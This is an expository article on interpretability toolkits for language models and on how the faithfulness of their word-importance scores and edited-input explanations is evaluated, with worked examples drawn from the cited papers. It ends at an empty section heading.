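# Explaining the predictions of language models: what interpretability toolkits claim and how their explanations are evaluated

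## Why explanations of a prediction are hard to check

A language model is a neural network that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then computes an output for new text, such as the next word, an answer to a question, or the label "positive" for a film review. It computes this output using millions or billions of numbers that were set by training rather than chosen by a person. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, why a network gave a particular output. Some of its methods are packaged as software toolkits. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) presented an early general toolkit for text in *AllenNLP Interpret*, which they framed around a puzzled developer's question, "why did my model make this prediction?"

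Interpretability software can easily compute an explanation for any input, but the explanation is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of why the model made its prediction.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A classifier uses the embeddings of the whole input to compute a probability for every label, say 0.97 for positive and 0.03 for negative, and predicts the label with the highest probability. A gradient measures how fast the model's output (or its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce) changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly.

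### One review, three explanations

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) discusses a real film review from IMDB. The reviewer calls the film an interesting pairing of stories, admires the depth of the characters, praises the cast's "outstanding acting abilities" and ends with a score of 7/10. The classifier, which labels 95.9% of test reviews correctly, predicts "positive", and the problem is to explain why.

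One form of explanation highlights words. A method gives each token an attribution score, a number representing its importance to this prediction, and a saliency map displays the scores by shading the important tokens. For this review, the map might shade "impressed", "outstanding" and "7/10".

An explanation can also be an edited input. MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, looks for a small, fluent change to the text that reverses the prediction. It blanks out the tokens with the largest gradients, has a second language model fill the gaps given the opposite label, and searches for the smallest share of blanked text that still reverses the prediction. In this example, it changed the rating from 7/10 to 4/10, and the prediction went from positive to negative although all the praise was still there.

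An explanation can also be a written reason, which a chat model will supply on request: "The review is positive because the writer admires the acting and the characters." (That sentence and the shading above are invented for illustration; the edit is real.)

The written reason leaves out the score, but the edit suggests that the score matters a great deal. Ross and colleagues investigated this in 902 reviews where a very small edit had been enough to change the prediction. When the target was a negative prediction, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would suggest, and when the target was positive, it removed "4/10". They concluded that the classifier may disregard everything else when a review contains a score. Their caution is justified, because swapping 7/10 for 4/10 removes a favourable cue and also adds an unfavourable one. The edit therefore shows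 that a 4/10 can outweigh the praise, but not that the 7/10 produced the original positive label.

Quite different edits can reverse the same prediction. For 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues had edits by people that, like MiCE's, reversed the classifier's prediction. On average, MiCE changed only about 30% of the tokens that people had changed. We can't tell from the edits alone which is closer to the reason for the prediction.

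### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard way to sort out such cases comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that separates two qualities earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines both in nearly the same terms.

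An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model computed, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a classifier with a separate text generator attached, trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator will produce plausible sentences because they resemble what people write, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier computed. The written reason for the film review may well have the same problem.

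The opposite case, a faithful explanation that looks absurd, arises whenever a model uses a shortcut, a superficial cue in place of the intended evidence. "It was the 4/10" is a poor reason for calling a glowing review negative, and probably the true one. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, give a starker example. They trained a model on multiple-choice questions about a passage of text, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. An attribution method that gave the question almost no weight in these cases might be reporting the truth, and a human reader would take it for broken. (An empty question is an odd input, so the result is a strong hint about normal use and no more.)

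The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters because people act on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an explanation nobody believes. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes the same point about doctors who accept a decision-support system's explanation without checking it, and argues that current language models are prone to giving explanations that are more plausible than faithful. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

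### Why there is no answer key

As Ju and colleagues point out, a deep model is a black box because its calculation is too complicated for people to understand, even though anyone who holds its parameters can print out every multiplication between the review and the label. We lack a translation of that calculation into reasons and an agreed definition of when such a translation is correct. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard answer to what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) worked with the same informal definition while granting that it was loose. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still starts from the premise that no observable ground truth exists and that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with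 its own assumptions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasons. To do so, they would have to know those reasons already, and then they would not need the explanation. People can judge only whether an explanation sounds right, which is called plausibility. Machine learning methods are usually scored against correct answers collected from annotators, but this does not work for explanations because the annotators do not know the model's reasons either.

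Annotators can also supply gold labels, which here mark the words they consider relevant to the right answer. Comparing an explanation with these labels tests whether it matches what the model should have done, which may differ from what it did. The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. If a classifier calls a glowing review negative because of a 4/10, an explanation that highlights the score is correct, but it would fail against the labels of an annotator who marked the words of praise. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude both human judgement and gold labels from any test of faithfulness. For related reasons, they also exclude measures of how well users perform with the explanations.

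Ju and colleagues accept most of this argument but keep a small role for human labels. Many attribution methods use no human annotations, so when their scores match people's, the match presumably comes from the model. Agreement is therefore weak evidence for a method, though disagreement is not evidence against it. The argument's first premise also has a gap, because a person may know one fact about a model, such as that changing a score reverses the prediction, without understanding the rest of it. That fact can be enough to expose a false explanation. Researchers can even build a model so that they know its reason beforehand. Human opinion therefore cannot serve as a general answer key, but partial knowledge of particular models can still be used to check explanations.

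### Three working assumptions

Without a definition of faithfulness, researchers have tested explanations for properties they think a faithful one should have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Researchers who accept this assumption can look for a counterexample to an explanation method by training a second model to imitate the first. If the method explains the two models differently, they can conclude that it is unfaithful. Part of the dispute over whether attention weights can serve as explanations involved tests of this kind. The assumption also justifies tests of fidelity. If the explanation can itself make predictions, as a decision tree can, researchers count how often its predictions match the model's.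 Otherwise, people can try to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence against this assumption, though only in very small networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which is addition on a clock face with 59 hours. The first two designs they compared both learned to place the numbers on a circle. One then added the two angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The other took the midpoint between the two numbers, which falls inside the circle, and found the answer from the pizza-like slice that contained the midpoint. The difference showed in the gradients, which were almost identical for the two inputs in the pizza network (a similarity of 99.37%) but not in the clock network (33.36%).

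Two networks can learn to do the same sums by different procedures, and a method that explained both in the same way would be wrong about at least one of them. One could still defend the assumption that networks making the same predictions work in the same way, because the numerical scores behind the answers followed different patterns in the two networks, so their predictions were not strictly the same. But then an imitation would have to match the original's scores as well as its labels before a difference in their explanations counted against an explanation method, which is a very demanding condition.

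The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output. Researchers apply this by changing an input slightly and checking whether the explanation stays the same. A single bad pair is enough to refute a method, but confirming one would require checking a vast number of pairs. The test also suits images better than text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

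Ju and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning can change when small edits to its input leave the prediction the same. To detect such a change without relying on an explanation method, they built a sentiment model with two stages. The first stage selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second predicts the label from those words only, so a different selection means the prediction is based on different information. They then replaced words with near-synonyms and searched for versions that kept the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they altered 10% of the words, they found versions of 31.8% of the sentences whose selected words had nothing in common with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. When they altered 20%, the figure was 50.5%.

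The search was for worst cases and the two-stage design is unusual, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an ordinary classifier changes the grounds for its predictions. They do show that a model can change its grounds without changing its label. This is possible because a binary label carries very little information. Even two unrelated processes that each guessed at random would agree half the time. An explanation that seems unstable may therefore be accurately reporting a change in how the model reached its prediction.

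The *linearity assumption* underlies all highlighting. It says that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the contributions of different parts are independent. Put as a formula, the model's score for an input of *n* tokens would be

score = *b* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

where *b* is a constant and each *aᵢ* depends on token *i* alone. If something close to this holds, a saliency map can be faithful, and there is a natural test for it: erase the tokens with the highest scores and the prediction should change, erase those with the lowest and it should not. (The measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency turn this idea into numbers.)

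A word's importance is seldom independent of the other words in the text, as this assumption requires. Ju and colleagues quote a fragment of a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite", in which "favorite" is praise in itself but part of a complaint in context, so a single score for the word can't represent both. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which a name in the claim matters because it also appears in the evidence, so the importance belongs to the pair. Redundant words also cause problems. If a review contains two words that are each sufficient for a positive label, erasing either one leaves the label unchanged, and a method that tests words one at a time will rate both as unimportant. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe the criticism of this assumption as justified.

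### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

By 2020, these tests usually produced counterexamples. Someone would propose a method, someone else would find inputs on which it broke one of the assumptions, and the method would be judged "not faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely and thought it unproductive. They reasoned that an explanation is an approximation, simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and must differ from that process on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Their argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the deviations are or how often they occur, which anyone who wants to use an explanation needs to know.

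They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by region of input. A method might be good enough for explaining sentiment predictions on film reviews but useless for question answering. A region can be a group of similar inputs or a single input, so a method with known failures could still be trusted where it works.

Whether a model explains its own predictions faithfully can depend on the model, the task and the form of the explanation. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked chat models to explain their own classifications through edited inputs, lists of important words or blanked-out text, then checked whether the models behaved accordingly. On film reviews, edited inputs were the most faithful form for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blanked-out text for Falcon 40B. The ranking also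 changed with the task. For the largest Llama 2 model, edited inputs were faithful only on film reviews, and word lists only on two of the other three datasets.

A usable graded claim would therefore have to name the model, the task and the region of inputs. An example might be that, for a particular classifier on IMDB reviews that contain a numerical score, replacing the highest-scoring token reverses the prediction in at least nine cases out of ten. The claim would also need a threshold, since Jacovi and Goldberg want to be able to call a method *sufficiently* faithful for a purpose, and a method that is faithful enough for debugging may not be faithful enough for use in court. They left the formal definition to the field. One difficulty is that users must be able to recognise the region in advance. A claim that an explanation is faithful wherever the model does not use a shortcut does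 not help a user who is consulting the explanation to find out whether the model uses one.

A scale also makes it easier to excuse failure, as any bad result can pass for a low but respectable degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which adopts the graded view, pairs it with a condition that guards against this: the check must be capable of refuting the explanation. Researchers have tried to meet that condition with several kinds of evidence:

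- mathematical proofs about what attribution scores can and cannot reveal
- removal of the words that an explanation marks as important, with the model left as it is or after retraining it on the altered text
- comparison with explanations of random or alternative models
- models in which researchers have planted a known reason
- studies of what people can do with an explanation, and of how far it matches their own
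- for explanations that a language model writes about itself, checks on whether its behaviour agrees with its account
- tests of the faithfulness metrics themselves

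## What AllenNLP Interpret and later toolkits compute and claim

Wallace and colleagues built AllenNLP Interpret as an extension of AllenNLP, a language-processing library from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose explanation methods that need only a model's gradients, because these can be computed for almost any neural network, whatever its task or design. The toolkit has three methods that score words and two that edit the input. The demonstrations covered six tasks, including classifying a text, tagging the names in a sentence and filling in a missing word.

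### From a prediction to a score for each word

When AllenNLP Interpret computes the loss, it puts the model's own prediction in place of the correct answer, because the aim is to explain what the model did, including when it was wrong. If a classifier calls a glowing review negative, the toolkit computes the loss for "negative". For a classifier, this is usually

L = −log p(ŷ | e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where ŷ is the label the model predicted and eᵢ is the embedding of token *i*. The loss is near zero when the model is sure of its prediction and grows as the probability of ŷ falls. Some models make several predictions about one text. An entity tagger, for instance, labels each name as a person, an organisation or a place. The toolkit then computes a separate loss for each label and explains them one by one.

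The software next differentiates the loss with respect to every embedding, which gives each token a gradient gᵢ = ∂L/∂eᵢ that is typically several hundred numbers long. To turn this into one score, Wallace and colleagues take its L2 norm, which is the length of the gradient as a vector:

scoreᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(sum of the squares of the numbers in gᵢ)

According to AllenNLP's documentation, the software also normalises the scores, so they show how a token compares with others in the same text, not how large its gradient was.

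This is the *vanilla gradient* method. It identifies the tokens whose embeddings would change the loss fastest if they shifted very slightly. However, a point close to a word's embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. The norm also discards the sign, so a word of praise and a complaint in the same review get the same shade on the map if slight shifts in their embeddings change the loss equally fast, even though one supports the predicted label and the other counts against it.

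Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, set out to fix a different fault. A model's output often rises with the evidence and then levels off, and from that point the gradient is close to zero even for the inputs that brought it there. Their method, *integrated gradients*, therefore collects the gradient at many points between a baseline input, which is meant to carry no information, and the real one. For the *k*-th number in the embedding of token *i*, the attribution is

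IGᵢₖ = (eᵢₖ − e′ᵢₖ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(e′ + α(e − e′)) / ∂eᵢₖ] dα

where F is the output under study, e is the real input, e′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 enough. AllenNLP Interpret uses all-zero embeddings as the baseline and the loss as F.

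The method's main attraction is *completeness*, which means that the attributions for all the numbers in all the embeddings add up to F(e) − F(e′), the change in output between the baseline and the real input. A user can therefore read them as shares of that change. But AllenNLP Interpret applies the L2 norm here too, and the shares no longer add up. Suppose the output rises by 0.3 because one token contributes +0.5 and another −0.2, each through a single number in its embedding. The norms are 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. Within one token, contributions of +0.3 and −0.3 from two numbers in its embedding cancel out, but their norm is about 0.42. Adding the attributions within each token instead would have kept both the sign and the total.

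Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by axioms such as completeness because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of an unnatural input, a flawed model and a flawed explanation method. For example, if someone scrambles the highest-scoring pixels of an image and the model's confidence falls, the method may have found the pixels that mattered, or the confidence may have fallen only because the scrambled image is unlike the training images.

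The third scoring method came from work on image classifiers, where gradient maps tend to be speckled with pixels that look irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the gradient for one pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They proposed averaging the gradient over *m* noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/m) × Σⱼ ∂L(e + εⱼ)/∂eᵢ, with each εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

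For text, AllenNLP Interpret adds the noise to every embedding. SmoothGrad measures roughly the same thing as the vanilla gradient, but over a small neighbourhood around the input instead of at a single point. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth. They also acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network works, in which case smoothing would make a map more plausible but less faithful.

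### Editing the input with HotFlip and Input Reduction

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to fool classifiers with as few changes to a text as possible. Replacing token *a* at position *i* with token *b* moves the embedding at that position from e_a to e_b, and the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∂L/∂eᵢ

One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every possible replacement at every position by its estimated effect. Trying them all would take a separate run for each. AllenNLP Interpret makes the replacement with the largest estimated effect, runs the model again, and repeats this until the prediction changes. The ordinary version looks for replacements that raise the loss for the current prediction, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to changes in wording. In the targeted version, the user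 names a different label and the software looks for replacements that would produce it.

The software runs the model on the edited text, so the change in prediction is measured, although the ranking that led to it was an estimate. How much we learn from the change depends on the replacement. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly changed single characters. When they tried whole words, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left common function words alone. Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The example in the AllenNLP Interpret paper uses a much looser replacement. In a review ending "I would recommend it to anyone!", HotFlip replaces "anyone" with "inadequate", and the prediction goes from positive to negative. This shows that "inadequate" can outweigh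 the praise, much as a 4/10 could in the IMDB review, but we learn almost nothing about the role of "anyone".

Input Reduction works in the opposite direction and keeps the prediction fixed while shortening the text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of a word as the confidence the model loses without it:

importance(i) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without word i)

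Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per word. They approximate it by the dot product of the word's embedding with the gradient of the output, which gives all the scores in one forward and one backward pass. The algorithm is then:

1. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
2. Remove the word with the lowest importance.
3. Run the model on the shortened text. If the prediction is unchanged, go back to step 1. Otherwise put the last word back and stop.

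A more thorough version uses beam search to look for the shortest text. It tries removing each of several low-scoring words (up to five) and follows the alternatives in parallel. Both versions show the user how little of the input is enough for the model to make the same prediction. Feng and colleagues found that the remaining words often made no sense to people.

The sign also affects the order of removal, because under the definition above a word that counts against the prediction has negative importance and is removed first. Wallace and colleagues describe the criterion only as the smallest gradient value. A reader who took this to mean the smallest norm could keep the same word until last, because its gradient is large.

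### A worked example with a known function

Some of the difficulty in reading these scores has nothing to do with the complexity of language models. It already arises with the function

F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

which adds two numbers and caps the total at 1. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The inputs could stand for two redundant words of praise in a review.

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the cap, so a slight change in either input leaves F at 1 and both gradients are 0. SmoothGrad also gives 0 unless the noise is large enough to bring the sum below 1. For integrated gradients, the straight line from the baseline passes through the points (α, α), where F = min(2α, 1). The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each input receives

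(1 − 0) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5

and the two shares add up to F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1, as completeness requires. If we delete one input by setting it to 0, the other still brings the total to 1 and the output does not drop at all.

| What we compute | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in F when we delete this input alone | 0 | 0 |
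| Value of F when we keep this input alone | 1 | 1 |

Deleting both inputs takes F from 1 to 0, so it would be odd to say that neither matters, although that is the natural reading of the gradient and the single deletions. Because the inputs are tied, Input Reduction would arbitrarily remove one and keep the other. HotFlip would estimate that no replacement has any effect, although replacing x₁ with −1 would bring F down to 0. Integrated gradients look the most sensible here, but they depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), both attributions would be 0, because F is already at its cap where the path begins.

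All these numbers are correct. We already know F completely, so studying it further won't settle which number is the importance of x₁. "Importance" could mean the effect of slightly changing an input, the input's share of the difference from a baseline, the effect of removing it, or whether it is enough without the others. A score can be right or wrong only after someone chooses one of these meanings.

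### What the demonstrations established

Wallace and colleagues gave BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient." BERT assigned probabilities of 47.1% to "nurse", 16.4% to "woman" and 10.0% to "doctor". The vanilla gradient map highlighted "her" and "emergency". Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT uses these two words to predict "nurse".

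They computed the probabilities and the lengths of the gradients, and inferred that BERT uses the words. This is a bigger inference than it looks. Since a gradient's length has no sign, a high score for "her" could mean that the word makes "nurse" more likely or less likely. The score also doesn't show that "her" favours "nurse" over "doctor", as it would have to for this to be a case of gender bias. Replacing "her" with "his" and running BERT again would have been a simple test, but the paper doesn't report one. The inference may well be right. "Mother" and "girl" were also among the five most probable words, which suggests that the pronoun had some influence, but that evidence comes from the predictions, not the map.

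The claim about the entity tagger has firmer support. Input Reduction shortened a sentence separately for three of its tags and left "named" for a person, "at" for an organisation and "in downtown" for a location. The software ran the tagger on the shortened text, so we know that these words were sufficient for those predictions. Wallace and colleagues present the result as a decision rule that the model predicts a location when it sees "in downtown". To show that this rule holds for other sentences, someone would have to put "in downtown" into many texts, including next to names that are not places, and count the tags. The result also doesn't show that the tagger relied on the phrase in the full sentence, where other words may also have been sufficient, as x₁ and x₂ both were in the worked example.

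Other demonstrations suggest that a reading-comprehension model relies on words shared by the question and the passage, that a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another predicts a contradiction because of the word "politics", and that the phrase "tony hawk style" led a sentiment model to a wrong positive label. These shortcuts are plausible and are good hypotheses to test, but the paper reports no evaluation of faithfulness for any model. This omission doesn't contradict the paper's explicit claims, which are about flexibility and usefulness. The paper is a short description of software that Wallace and colleagues presented among the system demonstrations at a 2019 conference. Still, it gives developers no evidence that the toolkit correctly explains why a model made its prediction.

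The AllenNLP library is in maintenance mode, according to a notice at the start of its documentation. The developers no longer add features or upgrade the software it depends on, and they promised to deal with bugs only until 16 December 2022. The last release, the Allen Institute for AI's *allennlp 2.10.1* (2022), dates from 18 October of that year. In the same notice, the developers asked for someone to maintain the Interpret component, saying that there was no alternative to it. Other toolkits were already computing the same kinds of explanation, though people with AllenNLP models may have had no alternative.

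### Later toolkits and the tests they include

Two of these toolkits appeared in 2020. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser-based program from Google. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's library for models that process text, images or sound and are built with PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. Three others work with language models in the format of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts trained models that anyone can download. They are *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), which covers classifiers; *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which covers models that generate text; and *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which covers both.

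| Toolkit | Explanations | Built-in tests of the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Three gradient maps, HotFlip, Input Reduction | None |
| LIT | Gradient maps, LIME, attention displays, edited inputs | None, but users can edit the input and rerun the model |
| Captum | Many gradient-based and perturbation-based scores | Infidelity, maximum sensitivity |
| ferret | Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP | Three faithfulness metrics, three plausibility metrics |
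| Inseq | Gradient-based, attention-based and perturbation-based scores for generated text | None |
| Interpreto | Ten attribution methods, concept explanations | Insertion and deletion, seven metrics for concepts |

**LIT**, by Tenney and colleagues, shows saliency maps next to an editor, so that users can edit the input to test what a map suggests. In one case study, a BERT sentiment classifier had correctly labelled all 56 sentences containing "not" in a standard set of film reviews. To check whether it handled negation, they examined the negative sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important. When they deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive. These edits are better evidence than the maps alone because they show the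 direction of the effect. But they test only one sentence, and the second edit adds a strongly negative word as well as removing "ultimate".

LIT can also provide evidence of bias without a saliency map. Tenney and colleagues used it to examine a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to, on sentences about occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model got male pronouns right 83% of the time and female pronouns only 37.5%. This gap, measured over a set of sentences, supports a claim of gender bias much more strongly than the highlighted "her" in the BERT demonstration, but it doesn't explain any single prediction.

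The *Learning Interpretability Tool* tutorial from PAIR, the Google team behind LIT, warns that a token can score zero in a gradient map either because it is irrelevant or because the model's response to it has levelled off, and that there is no simple way to tell which. This warning applies exactly to the worked example.

**Captum.** Kokhlikyan and colleagues recognised that visual explanations can mislead and included two numerical tests. The first, *infidelity*, checks whether an explanation predicts what happens when the input changes. If Φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change subtracted from the input, infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction:

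infidelity = average over I of [I · Φ − (F(x) − F(x − I))]²

Lower infidelity is better, but the score depends on which input changes are tested. For the capped sum at (1, 1), very small changes leave F at 1, so the gradient (0, 0) gets a perfect score of 0. If the change deletes both inputs, F drops by 1 but the gradient predicts no drop, so its error is 1. Captum handles integrated gradients slightly differently, by adding up the attributions of the deleted inputs. This gives an error of 0 when both inputs are deleted and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 when only one is. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of single deletions more accurately than integrated gradients, but is less accurate when both inputs are deleted.

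The other test, *maximum sensitivity*, is the largest relative change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a distance *r*:

maximum sensitivity = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

This measures stability, on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar explanations. A method that gave every input the same non-zero scores would get the ideal value of 0 without explaining any prediction.

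Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed infidelity and maximum sensitivity for integrated gradients on six very short film reviews. Infidelity was 0.00 for all six, and maximum sensitivity was between 0.02 and 0.05. But they changed the embeddings only very slightly, with noise on a scale of 0.03. This probably had little effect on the classifier's output, in which case even an explanation of all zeros would have scored 0.00 on infidelity, so these figures give little support to the method.

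Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation page also describes a more basic check, an option that reports how far the sum of the attributions differs from the total that completeness requires. A large difference means that the software approximated the integral badly. A small one confirms only that the arithmetic is right, not that the baseline was a good choice, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues leave to the user.

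**ferret.** Attanasio and colleagues wanted to help users choose between methods that disagree. Their gradient methods are not new implementations, as the source code of ferret imports them from Captum. They add two methods that work by changing the input:

- LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The score of a word is its coefficient in that linear model.
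- SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing a cost among participants: add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when each word arrives. There are far too many orders to try for a text of any length, so software has to approximate the average.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley value and integrated gradients disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path and so determines the result. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because it averages over both orders of adding the inputs, and the output rises only when the second is added. Both sets of scores are complete (they sum to the change in output from the baseline), and Sundararajan and colleagues call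 a preference for one over the other somewhat subjective.

ferret's three faithfulness metrics all depend on removing words. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the drop in probability when the important words go or when only they stay, and a third metric compares the ranking of words with the ranking obtained by leaving out each word in turn. Its three plausibility metrics measure in different ways how far the highlighted words overlap with those that human annotators marked.

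Attanasio and colleagues tried this on the sarcastic sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" (They write that the model predicted "negative", but the printed output shows a probability of 0.92 for "positive", and their discussion makes sense only with the printed figure.) SHAP gave each "great" a score of 0.35, whereas LIME gave the two words −0.07 and −0.24, which would mean they counted against the positive label. SHAP scored 0.41 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and LIME scored 0.01. On sufficiency, where lower is better, they scored 0.09 and 0.53. Attanasio and colleagues concluded that SHAP was the best explainer here and that the model relied on the word "great" regardless of context.

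That is a reasonable diagnosis of the sentence, but the metrics do not all agree. A version of integrated gradients had the best score on the leave-one-out comparison, 0.52 against 0.43 for SHAP, and the worst possible score on sufficiency. Part of the reason may be that ferret discards tokens with negative scores before computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This method gave every token a negative score, so there were no important tokens to remove or keep. Attanasio and colleagues also compared the methods on ten examples of hate speech, where SHAP again scored as the most faithful and the plain gradient as the most plausible, but ten examples are too few to recommend a method in general. The leave-one-out comparison would not help with the capped sum, because leaving out either input has no effect, so there is no ranking to compare with.

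Attanasio and colleagues wrongly say in their survey of other toolkits that Captum offers no evaluation procedures, when it has two metrics. Poché and colleagues correctly credit Captum with metrics in a similar comparison.

**Inseq.** A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a model that writes text predicts one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Sarti and colleagues therefore compute a table of scores for how important each input token is to each output token. Users can choose how to combine the scores from the numbers in an embedding into a score for the token, and token scores into a score for the word, a step the paper calls "fundamental but often overlooked". The paper's gender-bias study uses the L2 norm.

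Inseq also lets users explain why a model produced one output rather than another. For example, to explain why a model wrote "she" rather than "he", the software computes the gradient of the difference between the two words' probabilities. Comparing "nurse" with "doctor" in this way would have made the BERT example more informative.

To demonstrate this, Sarti and colleagues had a model translate Turkish sentences of the form "He/She is a ..." into English for 49 occupations. Turkish has a single gender-neutral pronoun, so the model had to choose, and it chose "she" only five times. They then compared the attribution scores with US figures on the share of women in each occupation. With the plain gradient, the score of the occupation word correlated with how far the occupation was from an even split (0.25). With integrated gradients, the correlation was only 0.09 and not statistically significant.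 The strongest correlation in the study, −0.44, came from the change in the pronoun's probability when they swapped "she" for "he", which involves no attribution. The model's behaviour was again better evidence of bias than the explanations. Inseq has no built-in faithfulness metrics for deciding between the two gradient methods.

Interpreto, by Poché and colleagues, offers four attribution methods that change the input and six that use gradients. By default, it multiplies each gradient by the input, gives scores for whole words, and explains the model's raw output before its conversion into probabilities. AllenNLP Interpret instead differentiates a loss and takes the norm of the result. The two toolkits may therefore produce different "gradient" maps for the same model and text. For evaluation, Interpreto can delete or insert words in order of importance and track the model's output. Poché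 and colleagues also checked the software on models they had built by hand.

The larger addition is *concept explanations*, which describe a prediction in terms of patterns in the model's internal activity. Interpreto splits the model at a chosen layer and records the activity there while the model processes a set of texts. It looks for recurring patterns in this activity and treats them as concepts. To name a concept, it collects the words or texts that activate it most strongly, and it may use another language model to generate a label. It then uses gradients to estimate how much each concept contributes to the output. The seven metrics for this process measure, among other things, how accurately the concepts reproduce the original activity, whether a second run finds the same concepts, and whether they help someone predict the model's output.

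In a small example with 100 news articles, the first ten labels included "Proper Noun Indicators", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which are hard to tell apart. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be vague or redundant. They add that when a concept makes no sense, the problem may be in the model, the method that found the concept or the label, and that there is no good way to tell which.

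They are also more cautious than Wallace and colleagues about what explanations can do. They recommend treating explanations as diagnostic evidence to be confirmed by other tests, and they warn that similar scores from different methods can mean different things. In one of their scenarios, a developer investigates an emotion classifier that makes mistakes although the highlighted words look reasonable. The concept explanations suggest that the classifier isn't separating "fear" from "sadness", so the developer checks the data and finds that two sources had numbered the emotions differently.

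### Toolkits for internal activity

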